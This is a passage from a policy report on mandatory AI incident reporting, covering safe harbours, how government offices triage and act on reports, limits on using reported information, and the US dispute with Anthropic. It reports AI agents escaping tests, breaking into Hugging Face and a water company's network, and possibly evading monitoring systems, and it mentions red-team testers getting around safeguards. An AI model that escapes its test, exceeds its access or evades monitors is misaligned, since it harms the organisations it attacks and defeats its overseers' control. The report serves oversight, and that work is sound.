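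Raising the chance of discovery to 40% works better than any of the waivers. The company reports, the victims get their compensation, and an incident costs the company 30 units, so it takes more care. Better logs, protected employees and audits therefore work better than waivers where a government can get them. With these numbers, waivers help when the chance of discovery is between 15% and 30%. Above 30%, the company reports without one. Below 15%, it stays silent even with the penalty waived, so a safe harbour would achieve very little where companies are unlikely to be caught.

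The November advice concerns action by regulators, which is the right kind of liability to limit. It would not by itself stop victims from suing, and that is good for victims, but it also means that a company worried mainly about lawsuits still has a reason to keep quiet. A workable safe harbour would reduce government penalties and leave compensation alone. It would apply only if the company:

- reported before the government or the public learned of the incident from someone else, or within the legal deadline if it discovered the incident later;
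- preserved its records and cooperated with any investigation;
- told the people affected;
- carried out a plan to fix the failure, which GovAI wants governments to require and follow up in any case.

Protection should not cover recklessness, and a company should lose it for lying or leaving out something important that it knew. Protection should also shrink when the same failure happens again. A developer whose agents escape through a known gap deserves some leniency the first time, because other companies can learn from its report. By the third time, the report contains nothing new and the developer has had two chances to close the gap.

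The relief's initial 12-month term would suit a trial, if someone measures the result. One measure is the share of known incidents that officials first heard about from the developer, rather than from a victim, a journalist or an employee. This is better than counting reports, since the count would also rise if agents misbehaved more often. Officials could work out the share for the summer of 2026 from what is already public, and compare it with the share at the end of the trial.

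## What the receiving office does with a report

Even an honest and complete report has no effect until someone in government works out what it means and acts on it. The offices that receive these reports have very different powers to do that. The EU AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order changes. California's Office of Emergency Services can read a report and pass it to other officials, but SB 53 gives it almost no other way to respond.

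### From receipt to follow-up

Suppose a frontier developer reports at 6 p.m. on a Friday that one of its agents got into a water company's network during a test the day before. The agent exploited a flaw in widely used remote-access software. The developer has stopped that agent but does not yet know whether others found the same flaw.

The office needs someone to read urgent reports whenever they arrive, including on a Friday night. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, and one person works about 1,700, so the desk needs at least five people. A small office could instead have staff take turns on call. The office also needs a well-publicised address and telephone number for urgent reports, so that developers don't write to a general inbox, as OpenAI did in Australia. An automatic receipt showing the time would settle later arguments about deadlines.

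The duty officer then checks whether the notice contains enough information to act on. This one does not name the software, so the officer cannot tell who else is exposed. In California it could still count as complete, because the law requires only a short description of the incident. The reporting section, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, gives Cal OES no express power to demand the missing name.

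The office then triages the reports, sorting them by how urgently they need attention. The Carnegie study *Trust but Verify* advises California to treat triage as one of the most important early design choices, because those choices will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The first sorting rules determine which incidents officials investigate, which in turn affects what they learn and what they later ask the legislature for.

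The Friday notice is urgent because other agents may be using the flaw and many other organisations may run the same software. Sorting reports by the damage so far would put it near the bottom, since the developer has stopped the agent and the water is still running. Sorting by the developer's own rating might do the same, because a company has reason to describe its incidents as minor. The notice would be more urgent still if another utility had reported strange logins on Thursday, so whoever sorts the reports needs to see all of them.

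A second reader can catch serious notices that the first misses, and the extra reading takes little staff time. If an office receives 2,000 notices a year, 20 of them serious, and a single reader misses one serious notice in ten, the office overlooks two a year. If a second reader also checks every notice and independently misses one serious notice in ten, the office overlooks about one every five years. At 15 minutes a notice, the second reading takes 500 hours a year, less than a third of one person's working year. The gain will be smaller in practice, because both readers can misjudge the same vague notice. The second reader should therefore have information the first did not, such as the victim's account or answers from a telephone call with the developer's engineers.

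Technical analysis needs two kinds of specialist. One studies the network records to find out how the agent got in and whether it left anything behind. The other understands how developers train and test models, and tries to explain why the agent left its test. Governments have many more people who can do the network analysis. California has placed its reporting portal with the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Under the statute on FindLaw, the center's response team is the state's main unit for detecting and responding to cyber threats. A team like that might close the case once the software company had fixed the flaw. But if the agent broke out because its test was impossible to pass honestly, the agent would probably look for another flaw next time.

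By Saturday morning a senior official has to decide what to do, even though the information is incomplete. The more harm an action would do, the surer the official needs to be before taking it. Suppose a second attack would do 100 units of harm and either of two actions would prevent it. Sending a warning, which does 1 unit of harm, is worthwhile if the chance of a second attack is above 1%. Suspending all the developer's agent tests, which does 30 units of harm, is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%. The official should send the warning at once and wait for the analysis before considering a suspension.

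The office should tell the software company first and give it full details, because the company has to write the fix. Water companies need only an instruction, such as to switch off remote access until Monday. California can already reach some of them through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network that circulates cyber warnings. Cal OES offers free membership to the state's public bodies, but not to privately owned utilities.

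The office then tells the developer what it concluded and whether it wants more information. Companies that hear nothing back may put less effort into reporting. Some American railway companies left their voluntary reporting scheme because they thought it achieved nothing. In the year before its enforcement powers began, the EU AI Office held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to Wilson Sonsini. Such conversations are a natural place for feedback, but they do not replace a warning to other developers that run similar tests.

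Some weeks later, someone has to check that the developer has fixed the problem, ideally by watching it run the test again.

| Step | Staff and skill | Legal power | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Duty officer, on call at all hours | To receive confidential material and protect it | Notices wait over a weekend or go to the wrong address |
| Completeness check | Case officer who knows what the analysts will need | To demand missing facts by a deadline | Files pile up that nobody can act on |
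| Triage | Two readers who can see all the reports | To override the company's own rating | Officials learn from the news that a report was serious |
| Technical analysis | Specialists in network intrusions and in model behaviour | To obtain records, question staff and test the model | The office's explanation repeats the company's |
| Decision | A named senior official, with a lawyer | To choose a response under published criteria | Weeks pass without a decision, or similar cases end differently |
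| Action | People who know the exposed industries | To warn, order or restrict | Victims hear too late, or an order disrupts the wrong users |
| Feedback | The case officer and an engineer | To share findings with the developer and others | Later reports get shorter and vaguer |
| Follow-up | Engineers who can repeat the test | To inspect, and to demand proof of a fix | The same failure comes back |

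### What each office can do

The possible responses below are listed roughly from mildest to most forceful. New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Response | California (Cal OES) | New York (DIGIT) | EU AI Office | US federal bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer questions | Yes, but the reporting section does not oblige it to answer | Yes, and it can write further rules | Yes, and refusing can bring a fine | Yes, mostly by agreement |
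| Warn those exposed | Can pass reports to certain public bodies | Can pass reports to other government bodies | Yes, within confidentiality rules | Yes; CISA already issues cyber warnings |
| Test the model | No | Perhaps, through a new research centre | Yes | Yes, by agreement, through CAISI |
| Seek a fine | Not by itself | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None specifically for failing to report an escaped agent |
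| Order a fix | No | Not in the RAISE Act | Yes | No general power |
| Restrict or withdraw the model | No, though the governor has proposed it | Not in the RAISE Act | Yes | Commerce Department, through export controls |

The EU AI Office can use every response in the table. Its officials may seek technical records, examine how models work, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The AI Act also lets the European Commission, which includes the office, require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

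California's law is far narrower. Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send, and may review those from the public. It may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't list private water companies, hospitals or other developers as recipients. Cal OES could presumably issue a general warning as part of its cybersecurity work without handing over the report, but the legislature should say so explicitly.

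The US federal government can restrict a model but has limited authority to require the information it needs to do so wisely. Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report that an agent has broken out of a test. NIST, the NSA and CISA receive notices only under voluntary guidance, and the White House is still designing its own reporting system. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models for 18 days after a warning from Amazon. Officials with this power especially need reliable reports, because restricting a safe model or leaving a dangerous one available can do serious harm.

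New York will have weaker powers than the EU but more ways than Cal OES to punish companies that do not cooperate. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027 and the state can take enforcement action against those that do not. A spokesperson declined to say what that action would be.

### Who will read the reports

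The unit that exercises the EU's enforcement powers had 36 people when those powers began in August 2026, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was already expanding the office with a new enforcement team.

Thirty-six people work about 61,000 hours a year between them. That is ample time to handle even thousands of incident notices if the office sorts them well, but the same unit also has to study developers' safety frameworks and Model Reports, evaluate models and pursue companies that break the rules. The total also does not show how many of the 36 can interpret an agent's records. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach and needed an AI model to do most of the reading. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

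No comparable figure is public for either state office. New York has a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, which could supply the knowledge of model behaviour that a financial regulator lacks. But capital funding pays for buildings and equipment, and reviewing frameworks is slower work than answering an urgent notice. Chip Dispatch doubts whether DIGIT will have the staff to enforce its 72-hour deadline. However, the large developers must pay DIGIT's costs, so its budget can grow with its work.

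California is also seeking expertise outside government. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations with enough technical skill to review AI models for safety risks, according to *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Cal OES could use them for the second kind of analysis, explaining why a model misbehaved. It would need contracts with them before an emergency, and a rule against hiring one that also works for the developer under investigation. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has studied the law closely.

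### The EU's inquiry into OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach gave the AI Office its first real test. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks. The Commission could only ask for information at that point, because its powers to compel answers did not begin until 2 August.

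On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler gives the date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the office, and he found its approach "very cooperative" until then. He did not find the letters simple, although the office called each one a "simple request for information".

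The inquiry became public on 14 October with Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The inquiry covers OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information because it had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the requests cover "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". It is unclear whether these requests were the August letters or later ones.

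"Insufficient" here means that the office decided it needed to know more, not that it found OpenAI had broken a duty to report. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A notice about an attack describes what the agents did, but the topics Virkkunen listed suggest that the office was missing information about the company's controls, which determine whether it could happen again.

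The office can also ask about things that OpenAI's invited investigators could not examine, especially the irregular activity in May. If OpenAI refused, it would risk a fine whether or not the breach itself was reportable. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The office could not impose such fines before August. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

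OpenAI confirmed its part in the breach on 21 July. The first formal requests went out 34 days later, and after 85 days the public learned that the office was dissatisfied. No finding, order or fine had become public by early December. That is a reasonable pace for examining a company's controls, and Hugging Face had already stopped the attack. But the agents had spread through its systems in a single weekend, so an inquiry at this pace could not contain an ongoing attack. An office needs a separate emergency procedure, with staff who can decide the same day.

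The office must also handle incidents that nobody formally reports. In the later RubyGems case, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The office can now also learn of incidents through tools for complaints and whistleblowers and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, as Mätzler describes. Someone has to compare what arrives through each channel, or the office could receive an employee's warning and a developer's reassuring report about the same event and never connect them.

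### One incident, several governments

From January 2027, a serious incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The developer might also notify federal agencies voluntarily, and ought to tell the government of any country where a victim is located. Each office will ask its own questions, and the engineers best able to answer them will also be trying to fix the problem. The offices may receive different accounts, because the company's lawyers will write each report to fit that government's definition of an incident.

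A common form with a shared incident number would remove most of the duplication. The developer would fill in the facts once and add whatever a particular law requires. One office could then lead the questioning of the company and share the answers with the other offices, provided they trust its staff and its ability to keep information confidential. Each office would still decide whether to act, because the same model may pose different dangers to a hospital in Illinois and a bank in Frankfurt.

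SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal reporting standard that developers can follow instead of the state's. This would spare developers from reporting twice, but the federal standard does not have to require any report to California. Cal OES could therefore excuse developers from reporting to it and stop learning about their incidents. It should insist on receiving a copy of each report before it accepts any federal standard.

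Published totals will also be hard to combine, because California and New York will both remove identifying details from their annual summaries. If California counted eight incidents and New York six, outsiders could tell only that the true total was between eight and 14, since both states might have counted some of the same incidents. With the shared number, the two offices could publish a joint total without naming anyone.

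States without a reporting law will normally receive no reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports with these states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan is concerned about models that companies run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public ones. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased research model. Without shared reports, a state with no reporting law has almost no way to learn about such a model.

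The proposal is attractive because the system already exists and New York's receiving office belongs to a financial regulator. But in most states, the people who would warn a hospital or a power company work in emergency management or cybersecurity, and presumably do not have access to a financial regulators' platform. Each state would have to choose someone to collect the reports and pass them to the right agency. Every extra recipient also makes a leak more likely, so New York would do better to send most states a short warning and send the full report only to those that can use it.

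### Whether a weak office is worth having

A sceptic could still object that an office with no power to act, and too little skill to analyse what it receives, will collect reports without using them. Some evidence supports this objection. The Commerce Department surveyed AI developers in 2024 and named no decision that resulted from the survey, and American investigators never open most of the reports that banks file on cash transactions.

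California's receiving office may have received few reports. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who leads the state assembly's committee on privacy and consumer protection, considers it unclear whether developers had to report any of the past year's incidents, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The receiving office had not published a count of reports by early December 2026, and its first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027.

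Defenders of the law reply that a legislature can start with reports and add powers as it learns. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and expects California to need stronger ways to evaluate models and fuller information on serious incidents. In November 2026 Governor Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and state authority to order immediate shutdowns in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State officials consulted Cal OES and four outside experts on the recommendations. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency and would require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model.

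So a government's powers can grow within little more than a year of a reporting law's signing. But the evidence that changed minds in California came mostly from companies, victims and journalists, who publicized incidents that the reporting law may not have covered. Confidential reports seem to have contributed little. The EU is a better example for defenders of mandatory reporting. Its AI Office spent a year receiving information from developers and talking to them, and it sent its first formal requests three weeks after it gained the power to compel answers.

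A legislature can authorise shutdowns in one vote, but officials need longer to learn how to use that power well. An official who orders a shutdown has to know which versions of the model are dangerous, where they are running, and which hospitals or emergency services depend on them. California should therefore hire analysts while the shutdown bill is still under debate. It could also immediately give Cal OES the modest powers to demand answers from developers and to warn anyone at risk. A mistaken question or warning does far less damage than a mistaken shutdown, and the developers' answers would give the new analysts real cases to learn from.

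## Limiting how reported information is used and disclosed

The reports that developers must give a government office would together describe what the most capable models can do, how someone could get past their safeguards, and how well each company guards its weights. Thieves, rival companies, prosecutors and military planners could all use that information for purposes other than safety. Most reporting laws keep the reports from the public, but few limit what officials may do with them.

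### Theft, leaks and hidden failures

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed collecting AI companies' test results, details of how they protected their model weights, and the location and computing power of every large cluster. In its Federal Register notice, the department called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The reports would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which could steal them to learn where its targets were and what defences they had.

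An intruder has already broken into a government system holding reports of this kind. American chemical plants used to report their dangerous chemicals and security plans to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help keep the chemicals from terrorists. The reports described how much of each chemical a plant held, how the plant stored it, and what barriers and alarms protected it. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, in January 2024 the intruder installed a tool for running commands on a device connected to the system and used it several times over two days. CISA had encrypted the data and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, and it found no evidence that anyone had copied anything.

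In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) warned that the intruder might have seen anything submitted between June 2007 and July 2023. The agency still held these sixteen years of reports even though Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse six months before the intrusion. The files also included the names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers of workers and visitors whom the government had checked for terrorist ties. CISA could not warn these people directly because the law had not authorised it to collect their addresses, so it asked their employers to notify them voluntarily.

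CISA was also late to tell the companies, sending its letter on 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that The Record first reported the incident in March. Officials acknowledged it to reporters then, but the June notice was the first official disclosure, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. In April, a plant manager who had not seen the news would not have known that it might be wise to change the alarms.

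Stolen reports can also be worth money. In 2016 hackers got into EDGAR, the database in which listed American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In charges brought in 2019, the Commission alleged that the hackers took unpublished earnings announcements and that traders made at least $4.1 million from them. An AI developer's report on a model due out in three months could be just as useful to an investor, and a rival could use it to decide what to build next.

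Incident records may also contain the private data of people uninvolved in the incident. An agent's transcript can include the emails or documents it was working on, and OpenAI has admitted that its escaped agents leaked images from 53 ChatGPT users. Police normally need a court order to get a person's conversations, but if the government collected full transcripts, police might find those conversations in an incident file without one.

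### The US government's dispute with Anthropic

A government could also use reports to punish a company it dislikes. In 2026 the US government took severe measures against Anthropic, though there is no evidence that reported information had any part in them.

The contract dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply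 Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Two courts have reached different conclusions. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures, writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). In August, she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government, and that the company should have had a chance to respond before they took effect. By then, the government had backed away from its main security argument, that Anthropic had a back door into models running on military systems.

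In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). It also accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

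Neither court traced the measures to anything Anthropic had to report, and no federal rule then required frontier developers to report on their models. The closest thing to a report in the case concerns the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025 when it refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers later repeatedly cited the episode in court, although Judge Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious or even negligent.

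A reporting law would produce much more material of this kind. The government's remaining argument in California was that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. A report that a model had deceived its developer would seem to support that argument, even if a competitor's models did the same but the competitor had never checked for it.

In June, Amazon's warning about a weakness in Claude Fable 5 prompted the export controls against Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this was retaliation, and a way around a model's safeguards can be a good reason to restrict it. But the government took both actions against the same company within four months. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a proper use of a report from an improper one unless the law defines the difference.

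Military use raises a similar problem. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic under the same Act that President Biden had used to collect reports from developers. The Commerce Department openly planned to use those reports to judge which models were fit for defence products. It also does such surveys at the request of the Defense Department and the armed services, among others. No public evidence shows that the 2024 answers helped anyone build a weapon or attack a network. But a report that a model can find flaws in foreign-made equipment would interest people who break into networks as well as those who defend them. The NSA does both, and is one of the three agencies that now accept voluntary notices of control incidents.

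### What the existing laws protect

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 has the most detailed limits on what officials may do with a report, though it is not an AI law. The federal cyber rule under that act was still unfinished in November 2026.

| Law | Who may see a report | What they may use it for | Penalty for officials who break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
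| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Officials; the public only if the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence | Administering the Act, including studies of industry; no stated limit on later use | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful disclosure |
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES, with need-to-know access to reports on internal use; the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | No stated limit | None in the Act |
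| New York, RAISE Act | The receiving office, with restricted access to reports on internal use; other government bodies at its discretion | No stated limit | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act; foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | Applying the Act, with exceptions for warnings and criminal law | None in the article; staff discipline applies, and a company can seek damages from the EU |
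| US cyber-incident reporting law | CISA and other federal agencies | Five listed purposes; generally not to regulate the company that reported | None in the Act; a general law on trade secrets carries up to a year in prison and loss of office |

Section 705(d) forbids officials to publish or disclose confidential answers, but it does not stop them from using those answers for something else. The president can also lift the secrecy without asking a court or telling the company. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, a tighter clause from 1953 barred the disclosure of certain price-control information even to other federal agencies, with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department, but Congress removed it in 1992. The surviving text does not mention other agencies, so an AI company could not rely on it to keep an answer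 from the Pentagon. More helpfully, another part of the section requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before starting it and to check that no other agency already has adequate data.

The public-records exemptions in California and New York keep companies' reports from journalists and competitors but not from other officials. Cal OES must weigh several risks before it passes on a report, but it does not have to consider whether the recipient might misuse it. A candid incident report sent to Cal OES could therefore reach a federal department that is in a dispute with the company. California's exemption would not bind that department, since federal agencies apply their own information law.

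The EU has the best rules on collection. Under Article 78, authorities may request only what is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must also protect the data against cyberattack and delete it once they no longer need it. But the authorities decide when they no longer need it, and an office that hopes to study trends can always claim it still needs the data.

The American cyber law has the strongest limits on how reported information is used. Suppose a water company reports an attack and admits that its control panel had no password. Regulators may not punish the company using information they got solely from that report, unless they accept such reports in place of the ones they require themselves. Nobody can use the report as evidence in a lawsuit either. But an inspector can still visit and find the panel, and harmed customers can still demand the company's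 logs in court. Reporting therefore leaves the company no worse off, but it does not let the company hide evidence by putting it in a report.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a regulator could use the report to decide where to look and then claim to have found the panel independently. If a company ignores its duty to report and CISA has to subpoena it, the agency can pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators, which is a sensible limit on the protection.

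Legal protections can also expire. A separate American law shields companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, but a stopgap measure preserved it only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Engineers will write less candidly if they don't know whether their reports will be protected for as long as they are kept. An AI reporting law should ensure that everything the office receives under it stays protected even after the law expires.

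### Safeguards a statute would need

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can find flaws in a common make of network router, and that testers got past the model's safeguards in two hours. The office that receives the report wants to warn the router's maker. An intelligence agency wants to exploit the flaws before the maker fixes them. A prosecutor sees evidence of carelessness, and a military buyer wants to know whether to choose a different model.

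The law should list the permitted purposes narrowly enough to separate these readers. Three would probably be enough: preventing or responding to a specific danger from AI, checking that companies obey the reporting law, and preparing general rules. "National security" is too broad, because the intelligence agency, the prosecutor and the buyer could all claim it. The law should also forbid officials from withholding a reported flaw from the people who can fix it, even if an intelligence agency objects that the flaw could help it detect an attack on the country. Developers would have good reason to stop describing flaws if they expected the government to leave their customers exposed.

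Prosecutors should rely on evidence gathered without the company's report, unless they are prosecuting the company for lying in it. This restriction limits the evidence they can use, whereas a safe harbour reduces the penalty a company faces. It works only if prosecutors and safety staff don't share an office, a database or a boss who decides both safety matters and prosecutions. Otherwise, a safety analyst who had read the report could tell a prosecutor which server to search.

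The military buyer has a legitimate interest in avoiding unsafe models, but it can ask the developer for safety information as a condition of the contract. The developer then knows who is asking and why. If the safety office learns that a model already in military use is dangerous, it should warn the military as it would any other customer and tell it what to do about the danger, without handing over the whole file.

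Officials can reduce the danger further by collecting less. They rarely need a copy of a working method for bypassing safeguards. They could watch a demonstration at the developer's premises, record the result and leave the method there. Companies should also remove users' private data from transcripts before submitting them, unless investigators need it. But with the chemical reports, CISA collected too little information to reach the people whose details it held. An AI law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to forward the government's warnings to anyone affected.

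The number of bodies that hold full reports matters as much as what the reports contain, because any of them could leak. If each body had an independent 2% chance of leaking its set in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one holder and about 33% with twenty. This is a reason for any platform that shares reports between states to be selective about who gets them in full. Every recipient should first agree to the same limits on use and disclosure as the office that originally received the reports.

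Storage rules should assume that an intruder will eventually get in. Encryption keys should be protected separately, as CISA's were, which may be why the intrusion there did little known damage. The portal that accepts AI reports should also be separate from the archive, so that breaking into one does not give access to the other. The American cyber law requires at least the security that federal agencies use for "moderate impact" systems, where a breach would have serious effects. A file on how companies guard the most capable models should meet the stricter standard for systems where the effects would be severe or catastrophic.

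Deletion dates limit what an intruder can find. If the chemical plants' submissions had arrived evenly over the years and CISA had deleted each one after three years, the intruder could have reached only about a sixth of them. Age is an imperfect guide to when to delete a report, because an old security plan may still describe the current locks. Deleting everything would destroy evidence that legislators need for later laws, and perhaps proof that an official ignored a warning. The office could delete technical details once they are no longer needed, and by a fixed date at the latest, but keep statistics and a record of its own decisions for much longer.

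It should also log who opened each file, when and why, and have someone outside the team review the logs. An alert should go off if anyone downloads many reports at once. Logs make leaks easier to trace and may discourage officials from leaking, but they can't stop a leak.

Personal penalties are suited to cases where an official sells a company's report to a competitor. The Defense Production Act's maximum fine of $10,000 is tiny compared with what a frontier developer's plans could be worth, so the threat of prison matters more. Penalties do less when the misuse is government policy, because the officials are following orders. In that case the company needs a court that can overturn the decision.

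Courts will need better evidence than they usually have. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim because it saw no causal link between the company's advocacy and the government's action. A company that suspected officials of punishing it for a report would face the same difficulty. Logs of who opened the report would help. The statute could also shift the burden of proof. If a department opened a company's report and then acted against the company for a purpose outside the permitted list, the department would have to show that it had sufficient evidence from elsewhere.

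Court review can also be slow. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction and six months for a ruling on the merits. The government should therefore have to give a company written reasons and a chance to answer before acting on a report. In an emergency it could act first, as long as a judge reviewed the decision within days. This exception would have suited the Fable case, in which Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

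An independent inspector should check the logs and the sharing of reports every year, because a company may never learn that someone misused its file. The president can dismiss a federal inspector general, so the inspector should also report to Congress and should not replace the courts.

### Choosing what to publish

Secrecy keeps information from attackers, but it also protects officials who ignored a warning. The public still doesn't know what the Commerce Department did with the answers to its 2024 survey. Publishing information can help people who would misuse it, and cannot be undone. Deciding whether to publish is easier for each kind of fact than for a whole report.

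| Information | Who could use it well | Who could misuse it | When and to whom to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of incidents | Legislators, researchers | Few people | To the public, every quarter |
| General cause of an incident | Other developers | Few people, once the weakness is fixed | To developers at once; to the public after the fix |
| An unfixed software flaw | The software's maker | Attackers | To the maker at once; to the public after the fix |
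| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | Officials, outside experts, people at risk | Attackers, if the methods are included | Summary to the public; methods to officials and trusted testers |
| How a company trains a model to behave well | Other developers, researchers | Competitors | To the public where possible, without commercial details |
| How a monitoring system detects misbehaviour | Trusted testers | Attackers and misbehaving models | To officials and testers only |
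| Where the weights are and how the company guards them | Security inspectors | Thieves | Inspect on site, and keep as few copies as possible |
| What officials did with the reports | Everyone | Few people | To the public, every year |

The table separates methods for shaping a model's behaviour from safeguards for catching particular violations, a distinction made by Charnock and colleagues. A description of training methods will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but details of a monitoring system may show an attacker, or the model itself, how to avoid it. Companies can still publish an outline of their monitoring, as OpenAI has done for its internal coding agents.

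For the most sensitive safeguards, giving a few skilled outsiders access works better than publishing everything or keeping everything secret. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safeguards. The testers found several ways around the safeguards, including methods that worked on a wide range of requests, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Publishing the details might have attracted more testers, but it could also have attracted attackers.

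Kolt and colleagues want only the government to see how a company builds its models, but admit that a new training technique is hard to classify because it may make a model both safer and more capable. Releasing the technique may help every developer's models behave better but take away its inventor's commercial lead. If the safety benefit is large, the office could first ask the company to license or describe the technique voluntarily. Forcing the company to publish it may also raise free-speech objections.

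Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing one company's computing figures could push its competitors to speed up. Publishing an industry-wide trend would be safer, but there are so few companies that each could subtract its own figure and learn something about the rest.

The Hugging Face investigation is the best recent example of how a public report can help other developers. Although OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, any developer could use it to check its own tests for impossible tasks. If the report had gone only to one government office, other developers would have had to wait for that office to understand it and pass it on.

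Delaying publication can reconcile many of these interests, but only if the delay has an end. If officials may keep a report secret "until the risk has passed", they can usually find some remaining risk to justify keeping it secret. A better rule would require them to publish a summary once the company has fixed the weakness or after 90 days, whichever comes first, unless a judge or the inspector agrees to a fixed extension. The summary should name the company if the incident is already public, since removing the name would hide nothing.

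The office should publish facts about its own work without any such delay: how many reports it received, how long it took to act, which agencies got copies and for what purpose, and how often someone broke the access rules. CISA took almost five months to tell affected companies about an intrusion. If an intruder reaches the office's files, it should tell the affected companies within 72 hours, the time New York and Illinois will allow developers to report their own incidents.

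## Making the duty binding and lawful

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that reporting AI incidents to the government was "not optional". Curi and colleagues printed their statement in full that day. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the statement's main demand was that "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then act quickly to remedy any harm. The officials called this "a critical national security obligation" and warned that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate fixes, but they cited no law that a company would break by failing to report.

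### What the White House demand leaves out

A court can enforce a reporting duty only if someone with legal authority has imposed it and companies can tell what it requires. The table compares the statement with the six things a binding duty needs.

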